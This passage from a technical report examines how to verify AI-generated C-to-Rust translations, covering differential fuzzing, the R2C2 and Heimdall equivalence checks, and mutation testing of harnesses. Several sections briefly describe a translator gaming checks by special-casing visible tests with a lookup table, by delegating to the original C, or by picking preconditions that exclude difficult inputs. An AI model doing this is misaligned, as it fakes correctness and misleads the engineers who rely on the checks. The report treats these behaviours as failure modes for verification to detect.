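ACToR finds counterexamples in the program being translated, whereas TRAIL finds them in small programs that its Challenger writes. The model can misapply even an insight that survives every challenge and produce a wrong translation, so a translation written with TRAIL's advice still needs to be compared with the C.

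### Google's giflib rewrite

Adversarial search can also find errors in the C, as it did in the giflib port that Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes. The engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, kept the library's external function names so that existing programs could still call it. Gemini then repeatedly repaired the Rust while a differential test compared the decoded images bit by bit.

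One of the two faults that fuzzing exposed in the C was in the decompressor. The other, the out-of-bounds write, came from an earlier patch to giflib. Outside researchers later reported this second fault independently, and it received the identifier CVE-2026-26740. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026) describes a function that overwrites an existing block of image settings without checking the block's size, which lets a remote attacker crash the program. Google had replaced the C in its own systems by then.

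A harness that silently drops every input triggering undefined behavior in the C would have discarded this discovery. Such inputs shouldn't count against the Rust or go back to the translator, but someone should review them as possible security holes in the C, which other programs may still be using.

People still had to correct mistakes about pointer ownership and lifetimes (how long a reference to a piece of memory stays valid) in Gemini's first version. The worst problems were in the foreign function interface. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) likewise concludes that such translations need continued human oversight.

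These corrections matter more because Google then removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which reduced the longest delays. Rust's memory safety makes this reasonable for code the compiler can fully check. But an interface to C generally needs `unsafe` code, so the compiler can't guarantee memory safety in the part of the program where Gemini needed the most help. Comparing images might not reveal a memory error there either, since a program can misuse memory and still produce the right picture.

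### Solvers and proofs

A fuzzer can check an input only by running the code on it, while a solver can check many inputs at once. For VERT's hexagonal-number function, a solver can search for a value of n at which the C's n(2n − 1) differs from n², the sum that the incorrect Rust loop computes. It will return a value such as n = 2, where the C gives 6 and the Rust gives 4.

Loops make this harder because the number of steps depends on the input. VERT's model checker examines only a fixed number of steps and a fixed depth of recursion. If it works as intended, it can cover every input that stays within those limits, but with a limit of a hundred steps it would miss an error that appears only after a thousand. In VERT's released harness, the check did not work as intended because no execution reached the final comparison. RustAssure's symbolic testing also covers more inputs than ordinary tests,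 but not every possible execution.

A proof by induction can remove the limit. Suppose that the translator repairs the hexagonal function by adding 4i − 3 at each step instead of 2i − 1. After i steps, the result should be i(2i − 1). This is true at the start, when both are 0, and the next step preserves it:

```
i(2i − 1) + 4(i + 1) − 3  =  (i + 1)(2(i + 1) − 1)
```

The two functions therefore agree for every n ≥ 0, as long as the C doesn't overflow. If it does, the C has undefined behavior, so there is no result for the Rust to match. The same argument fails for the original Rust at the second step, which gives the counterexample n = 2.

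R2C2, the tool that Kim and colleagues used to check the translations of VERT's benchmark programs, produces proofs of this kind for real code. It compiles the C and the Rust to LLVM IR, a lower-level language that both compilers use internally, because researchers have no single mathematical model that covers C and Rust directly. It then tries to prove that the Rust refines the C, meaning that everything the Rust program can do is something the C program could also do:

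```
behaviors(Rust) ⊆ behaviors(C)
```

This definition needs no separate filter for undefined behavior. When a C program executes an undefined operation, the model allows any behavior, so the Rust can't be wrong on that input.

The proof also has to match up data that C and Rust store differently. One of Kim and colleagues' examples checks an array for duplicates. The C copies the numbers into an array whose size it sets at run time, while the Rust uses a `Vec`, a structure that holds a pointer, a length and a capacity. R2C2 treats both as the same list of numbers. It also describes library functions by their effect on such lists, so the proof can use the fact that sorting puts the list in order without examining how each library sorts.

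AI agents write the part of the proof that is specific to the program. Rocq, a proof assistant, then checks every step mechanically, so it will reject an invalid proof whether the agent was careless or trying to finish quickly.

Neither VERT nor RustAssure can find counterexamples for the three wrong translations that R2C2 identified. Those failures occur only under such extreme conditions that they are little evidence of how the tools compare on common errors. R2C2's proofs for 486 of the 519 translations are a larger advantage, because the other tools can report only that they found no difference within their limits.

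Using gpt-6.1-sol, R2C2 took an average of 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 per program. The programs average 13 lines, so this is about 22 cents a line, several times what ACToR spent per line on translating and testing, though the two used different models. More capable models completed the proofs for complex programs faster but were more expensive. R2C2 handles programs with a single public function, and a larger library would need a separate proof for each public function. Kim and colleagues also applied it to QOI, a small image compression library that reads and writes files. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes an unfinished checker that uses the same kind of mathematical model for concurrent C programs, which ACToR excludes.

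### What a proof rules out and what it assumes

A proof of equivalence over all inputs rules out special-casing because it must cover every input, including those no test uses. The lookup table for `clamp_digit` returns 0 for every string not in the table. To prove it correct, an agent would have to show that the C also returns 0 for all those strings, which is false for `"5"`. Knowing which tests the repair loop uses doesn't help the translator, because the proof doesn't depend on any tests.

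Proofs also solve the problem of selection. If the proof checker is sound, the chance `f` that a wrong attempt passes is zero, no matter how many attempts the loop makes.

Delegation is different because a wrapper around the original C behaves like the C. R2C2's model treats a call to a function it has no definition for as undefined behavior, so such a wrapper should fail. But if someone included the original C function in the library, the wrapper would be provably equivalent.

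Every proof also depends on its preconditions. The repaired hexagonal function matches the C for n ≥ 0, but for n = −1 the C returns 3 and the Rust returns 0. A proof that assumes n is never negative is valid, but the translation is still wrong for any caller that passes −1. Reviewers should compare the preconditions with how other code calls the function. An overly strong precondition can hide an error just as a missing test can, and a translator free to choose its own preconditions could use them to exclude difficult inputs.

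The definition of equality is also a choice. R2C2 compares returned values and interactions with the outside world but ignores internal steps, so a Rust version that took a thousand times as long could still refine the C. Treating a C array and a `Vec` as the same list also leaves out the `Vec`'s spare capacity. These choices are sensible for most programs, but the running time of a cryptographic function can reveal a secret key.

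R2C2 also relies on its descriptions of library functions and LLVM IR being accurate. If its description of a sorting function included behavior the real function lacks, a proof could succeed for a program that fails in practice. The proofs also assume that the compilers turn LLVM IR into machine code correctly. Many proofs share these assumptions, so experts can examine the assumptions once, whereas tests have to be examined anew for every program.

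### When the search finds nothing

For programs that such proofs can't handle, a repair loop has to rely on searches that can miss errors. Each counterexample returned to the translator becomes a visible test. By the end of ACToR's run, its translations pass nearly all the tests its discriminator wrote, however many errors remain. This pass rate is evidence that the translator responded to feedback, while the evidence that the translations improved comes from validation tests that neither agent saw.

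The two agents may also overlook the same inputs, especially when both use the same model. Running the C gives the right answer for `" 7"`, but this helps only if the discriminator tries a leading space.

Different kinds of search can find bugs that the others miss. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45. Only 25% of the bugs they reported were the same. Comparing reported bugs tends to underestimate the overlap, and dedicated experiments put it at about 60%. By either estimate, each tool would have missed many of the bugs the other found. The tools were looking for security holes in one program, so the figures may not apply to comparing two programs, but they are a good reason to use both a fuzzer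 and an agent.

It is hard to quantify how much evidence an unsuccessful search provides that a translation is correct. The statistical bounds for held-out inputs don't apply, because the agent picks each input after studying the last result. In the `fold` example, the discriminator's first two fuzzers found nothing new and the next one found four mismatches. Someone who had stopped after the second fuzzer could not have told the translation from a correct one.

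A team should set aside test inputs before the adversarial loop starts and keep them from both agents, because a discriminator that had read them could pass them on as counterexamples. Once the Rust is final, the team can test it on those inputs and run a new search with a different model and fuzzer.

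## Testing the check with translations known to be wrong

When a search finds no disagreement, the translation may be right or the search may be weak. Running the same check on a translation known to be wrong helps to tell which. Mutation testing repeats this with many planted bugs and counts how many the check catches. Of the 34 systems Hassnain surveyed, only Heimdall had a check that its developers had tested on wrong translations.

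### Planting one bug at a time

The tester starts with a translation that agrees with the C code, introduces one bug into a copy of it, and runs the check on that copy, which is called a mutant. If the check reports a failure, it has caught the bug. The tester then repeats the process with a different bug in a new copy.

Existing tools can automate this for Rust. cargo-mutants looks for places where it can insert a bug without making any of a project's tests fail. *mutest-rs* (Lévai, Shin and McMinn, 2026) presents another such tool. A team could apply one to an equivalence check by running the harness as one of the project's Rust tests.

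The mutation score is the share of planted bugs that the check catches:

```
Mutation score = bugs caught / planted changes that alter behavior
```

The denominator is hard to determine because some changes don't affect what a program does. The faithful version of `clamp_digit` processes each digit with `(n * 10 + digit).min(9)`. Changing the 10 to 11 leaves the function's result the same for every string, though it looks like a serious arithmetic error. When `n` is 0, both products are 0, and when `n` is 1 or more, both products exceed 9 and `min` reduces the result to 9.

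No check should reject that version, so counting it as a miss would lower the score of even a perfect check. A single input on which the outputs differ proves that a change matters, but a change can still matter when the outputs match on every input tried. Testers therefore often count every unexplained survivor as a miss, which may make the score too low.

### Planted bugs in the clamp function

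Suppose the visible tests for `clamp_digit` are again `"3"`, `"12"` and `"-1"`, and the held-out inputs are `" 7"` and `"5"`. The table's last column shows whether building the Rust without the C exposes the change.

| Change to the faithful version | Visible tests | Held-out inputs | Build without the C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit lowered from 9 to 8 | **caught** | missed | missed |
| Line that skips white space deleted | missed | **caught** | missed |
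| Vertical tab removed from the white-space list | missed | missed | missed |
| Function replaced by the lookup table | missed | **caught** | missed |
| Function replaced by a call to the C | missed | missed | **caught** |
| Multiplier changed from 10 to 11 (harmless) | – | – | – |

The visible tests catch one of the five changes that a check should reject, and all three checks together catch four. The two held-out inputs miss the lowered limit because neither contains a number above 8.

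The translation that calls the original C code belongs on the list because the team wants to reject it, even though it returns the right answer every time and so isn't a bug in the usual sense. Without it, the team could not have learned from any set of altered operators that neither set of inputs reveals when the Rust delegates its work to the C.

All three checks miss the bug involving the vertical tab, an obscure character that `atoi` treats as white space. The tester can catch it by adding an input such as `"\x0B7"`, which raises the score to 100%. But this fits the check to these particular bugs, much as a translator can fit its code to particular tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) cites earlier work that avoided this circularity by using one mutation tool to improve the tests and another to evaluate them. Holding back some of the planted bugs for evaluation would serve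 the same purpose.

### How many planted bugs Hassnain's harnesses caught

Hassnain used mutation testing on the harnesses from the re-test, planting bugs in translations to see whether the harnesses caught them. A harness that missed bugs would have made wrong translations look correct. Most of the planted bugs replaced an arithmetic or comparison operator or changed a constant by one. For VERT, some bugs made the Rust compute an integer expression in 32-bit floating point, which can't represent every large integer exactly.

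A bug counted as caught only if it produced a wrong output or a crash on an input for which the C is well-defined. The paper gives figures for eight of the eleven systems:

| System | Bugs planted | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| PtrTrans | 64 | 91% |
| FLOURINE, integer functions | 632 | 88% |
| VERT, integer functions | not given | at least 77.7% |
| AdaTrans | 410 | at least 75% |
| SACTOR | 109 | at most 63% |
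| VERT, array and floating-point functions | not given | at least 59.7% |
| His2Trans | 113 | 53% |
| ACTOR | 393 | at least 42.2% |
| C2SaferRust | 1,892 | 20% |

Some scores are minimums because a few bugs made the Rust program hang, and Hassnain did not count a hang as a catch. SACTOR's score is a maximum because its records don't separate wrong outputs from timeouts and differences in error messages.

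The number of inputs does not predict these scores well. The harness for VERT's integer functions ran 80 to 100 inputs per function and caught more than three quarters of the bugs, while the harness for C2SaferRust ran 8,574 cases on four command-line utilities and caught a fifth.

Hassnain looked into the C2SaferRust result and found 935 survivors that could not be shown to be harmless. Of these, 619 were in code that the inputs never executed, so a stricter comparison of outputs could not have caught them. The other 316 were in code that did run, as were the roughly 380 bugs that the harness caught. The harness therefore caught about 55% of the bugs in code that the inputs reached, or more if some of the 316 were harmless. The best way to improve this harness would be to find inputs that reach the rest of the code.

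A higher mutation score also makes a clean result stronger evidence that a translation is correct. One minus the mutation score is an estimate of `f`, the chance that a wrong translation passes, which we used earlier to calculate the share of accepted translations that are correct. Suppose that 70% of translations are correct before testing. Among those that pass a harness with a mutation score of 20%, about 74% are correct, which is only slightly better than before testing. With a score of 91%, the share rises to 96%.

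This reasoning depends on real errors being about as easy to catch as planted ones. In C2SaferRust's case they may be easier to catch, since even its weak harness found defects in three of the four utilities. Dividing the number of defects found by 20% is therefore the wrong way to estimate the total.

The scores help in comparing systems. Hassnain found no defect in 113 of ACTOR's 149 translations, but this gives only modest assurance that they are correct, because the harness may miss more than half of all bugs. A clean result for FLOURINE's integer functions is stronger evidence. ACTOR had a larger share of defective translations even though it was tested with the weaker harness, so the difference in scores can't explain that larger share.

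Results from small samples need caution, particularly those based on the 64 bugs planted in PtrTrans's single library. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) studied almost 15 million planted bugs (mutants) at Google and found that tests usually catch either all the bugs on a line or none. Ten bugs on one line therefore provide little more evidence than one. Google's system plants at most one bug per line, which also saves computing time.

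### Heimdall's symbolic check

Heimdall (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translates eBPF programs, which are small kernel programs that do jobs such as filtering network traffic, from C to Rust. To check a translation, it compiles both versions to the same kind of bytecode and derives formulas for what each does with an unknown input. A solver then looks for any input on which the two differ in their return value, stored data or reported events. If none exists, Heimdall records the translation as verified.

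To test this check, Dasu and colleagues changed a single field in a program's bytecode and compared the altered program with the original. Before the comparison, they ran each altered program in a separate interpreter and excluded those whose behavior had not changed. The check caught all 119 that remained. It also flagged every hand-picked pair of programs known to differ.

A check that rejected everything would have done equally well, so the researchers also compared programs with themselves, and all 359 comparisons passed. A team can run this kind of test before any Rust exists by comparing the C with itself and then with an altered copy, although this won't reveal mistakes in converting data between the two languages.

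If the mutants are a random sample of the bugs that matter, catching all 119 puts the miss rate below about 2.5% with 95% confidence, by the formula for held-out inputs. They probably aren't a random sample, because the interpreter removed any mutant whose behavior differed only on inputs it didn't run, and a change to one bytecode field is much smaller than many translation errors.

If the check handled an instruction incorrectly in the same way in both programs, the two mistakes could cancel out. To look for such errors, Dasu and colleagues compared the check's handling of 43 instructions with the interpreter's, using 200 random inputs for each. They also compared its results for ten whole programs with those of the Linux kernel. The only fault they report from these comparisons was in the interpreter.

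Some wrong translations can pass because of what the check assumes. It requires agreement only when every call to a kernel function succeeds, so the Rust may handle a failed call differently from the C. The researchers chose this because the C often ignores such failures and they want the Rust to handle them. The check also assumes that memory the C never initialized contains zeros.

The check is also weak on atomic operations, which prevent programs running at the same time from interfering with each other's updates. The formulas don't distinguish them from ordinary operations, so Heimdall separately counts the atomic instructions in each program, which Dasu and colleagues call a coarse heuristic. A planted bug that made the wrong update atomic instead of the right one would leave the count unchanged and could pass.

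Heimdall's results are still more credible than an untested success rate, because the 119 mutants it caught are evidence that its check does not accept almost anything. On 51 programs, coding agents worked until they believed their Rust was equivalent to the C. Their code always compiled, but the check found only 6 to 11 of the 51 translations equivalent, depending on the model. With feedback from Heimdall's checks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50 of the 51, and it produced verified translations for 109 of the full set of 115 programs.

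In a separate experiment, the researchers planted 16 bugs in the C instead of the translation, and Heimdall reported 13 of them. In the three it missed, the Rust behaved like the faulty C, so the equivalence check was right to accept it.

### Whether planted bugs resemble a model's errors

One objection is that language models rarely make mistakes like replacing `<` with `<=`. The Rust version of `tail` stored an option in the wrong variable, and His2Trans's `buffer_append_n` ignored its length argument. Many of ACTOR's errors came from assuming that Rust's number parser accepts the same text as C's. A harness could catch every altered operator in `clamp_digit` and still miss this kind of parsing error because it never tries a string with a leading space.

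Language models sometimes make errors that a mutation tool could also make. In two of FLOURINE's translations, the C computed `(1 << len) - 1` and the Rust computed `(1 >> len) - 1`, a change of one operator.

A team can also plant more realistic bugs by copying errors from published translations into its own, for instance replacing a faithful number reader with `str::parse` or deleting the code that handles empty input. The repair loop provides more examples, because every version it rejected on a well-defined input is known to be wrong. These versions can't fairly test the check that rejected them, but they can test a different one. For example, running the ordinary test suite on versions that a fuzzer rejected could show how many errors the suite would have missed.

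Another option is to have a model write subtly wrong translations. Each should come with an input on which the C is well-defined and the Rust behaves differently, to prove that the bug is real. The translations should come from a different model than the one that designed the harness. Canedo points out that people who choose bugs to test their own checks bring the same blind spots to both tasks, and this could apply to models too.

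Bugs planted by hand may also be harder to catch than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarizes earlier studies which found that carefully selected mutants can be a good indication of how well tests detect real faults, while hand-planted bugs can make the tests look worse than they are. Separate scores for each kind of bug are therefore more informative than a combined score.

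Petrović and colleagues used Google's records of important bugs and their fixes to look for a link between mutants and real faults. They asked whether mutation testing, applied when a programmer introduced the bug, would have reported a mutant that the existing tests missed but the tests added with the fix caught. They concluded that it would have, and that writing a test for the mutant could have prevented the bug.

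Zhao, Zhou and Cohen tested the link more directly in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026). They had 11 language models, two of them in two modes, write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. Models whose tests had higher mutation scores also found more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). But the correlation was weak among test suites written by the same model.

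A mutation score may therefore distinguish a strong check from a weak one but be too imprecise to rank two similar checks. The evidence is also indirect, because these studies tested ordinary software, where each test must include the expected output. In C-to-Rust translation, the expected output comes from running the C program, so the score depends more on the choice of inputs and how the two programs' behavior is compared.

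### Why line coverage is not a substitute

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, takes much less computation to measure than a mutation score. But it does not show whether the harness checks what those lines produce. Deleting the comparison from a harness would leave coverage unchanged but reduce the mutation score to zero.

Coverage can be misleading even when the comparison works. The three visible tests for `clamp_digit` run every line of the C and take both branches of each `if`, but they catch only one of the five planted changes. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger code. Most suites had line coverage close to 100%, but their mutation scores varied widely, and the correlation between line coverage and mutation score was 0.11. Suites with more tests tended to have lower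 mutation scores.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's results give more support to coverage. When they compared models, line coverage had a correlation of 0.62 with finding real bugs. Branch coverage, which measures how many outcomes of each decision the tests reach, had a correlation of 0.86, the same as the mutation score. A better model probably writes tests that both reach more code and check it more carefully, so the two measures rise together. Coverage wouldn't reveal the problem in a harness that reaches all the code but compares the wrong thing. It also isn't the best guide to choosing new tests, since Li and colleagues' coverage-driven loop produced worse translations than ACToR.

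Low coverage is still a useful warning, since a check can't catch a bug in code that never runs. Google's system plants bugs only in lines that the tests cover, because its coverage tool reports the lines they miss. A team that does the same should publish both its coverage and the share of planted bugs it caught. Counting only the bugs in code that ran would raise that share for C2SaferRust's harness from 20% to about 55% without making the harness any better.

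### Exposing a vacuous check with one bug

One planted bug is enough to expose a vacuous check, because such a check passes everything, whereas estimating a mutation score takes many bugs. A crude bug works best, such as making the function return −1 for every input. If the check still passes, the choice of inputs can't be the reason. This test would have revealed VERT's unreachable assertion in a single run.

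The team should plant a crude bug in every program, because a check can work for one program and test nothing in another. For example, VERT's released fuzzing command has inputs to replay for only two programs. If someone had planted a bug in just one of those two, the command might have caught it and given them false confidence in the check for the other programs.

Catching one crude bug shows only that the check can detect some bugs. Canedo found a subtler fault in the tests for an air traffic simulator, where aircraft waiting to land fly repeated circuits of a set width. A planted bug lowered their speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the circuits 24% narrower. The test allowed a difference of only 6%, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same faulty code. When Canedo took the expected value from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught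 8 more of the 46 bugs planted in that part of the program.

An equivalence check normally avoids this problem because its expected outputs come from the C. But part of the comparison can still depend on the Rust, as in this Python example:

```python
n = len(rust_output)
if c_output[:n] != rust_output:
    report_failure()
```

If a harness compares only as much of the C output as the Rust program prints, a translation that prints the wrong text fails, but one that stops halfway through the correct text passes, as does one that prints nothing. Testing the harness with a translation that deliberately cuts its output short would reveal this fault. Replacing the comparison with one that always fails would not, because that only tests whether the harness reaches the comparison.
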